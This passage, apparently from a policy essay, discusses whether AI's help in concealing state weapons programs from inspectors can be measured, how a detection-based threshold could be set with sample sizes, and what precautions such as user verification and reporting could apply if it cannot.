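The sceptics are probably right that AI's help in concealing a whole program can't be measured. Their argument is weaker for narrower questions, such as whether AI helps a false declaration survive a defined set of checks by trained inspectors. Researchers could put bounds on that effect with a realistic number of exercises and update the result for each new generation of models. The result would cover only one route to concealment, but AI seems likely to help most on that route.

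### What a threshold could rest on

If uplift can be bounded, a threshold could work much as it does for weapons-making. A developer or government evaluator would have to show that the largest plausible fall in detection is below an agreed figure. If AI actually made no difference, it would take about 100 exercises in each arm to show that the fall is under 20 percentage points, and about 400 to show that it is under 10. In practice the threshold couldn't be set much below 20 points, so a model that cut the chance of detection from 60 to 45 percent could pass.

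A rule about concealment alone might also restrict models that help searchers more than hiders. But a company can't decide which side will use its model better, so whoever writes the rule would have to state whether they assume that searchers have the model too.

If AI's help to concealment can't be bounded, any figure for it would give false confidence. Developers could instead base a threshold on a capability, such as keeping thousands of records consistent over many months. But accountants, hospitals and inspectors want that capability too, so companies will build it anyway. Every leading model would soon cross the threshold, and governments would learn nothing about weapons from that.

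In that case, precautions that don't depend on measurement make more sense. Companies could verify who is using their most capable models and agree with governments when to report suspicious requests. Anthropic already promises to identify the most worrying paths to new chemical and biological weapons and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting them early. It could extend that promise to state programs. None of these measures would affect a government that runs its own model, so inspectors would still need physical samples and access to sites.
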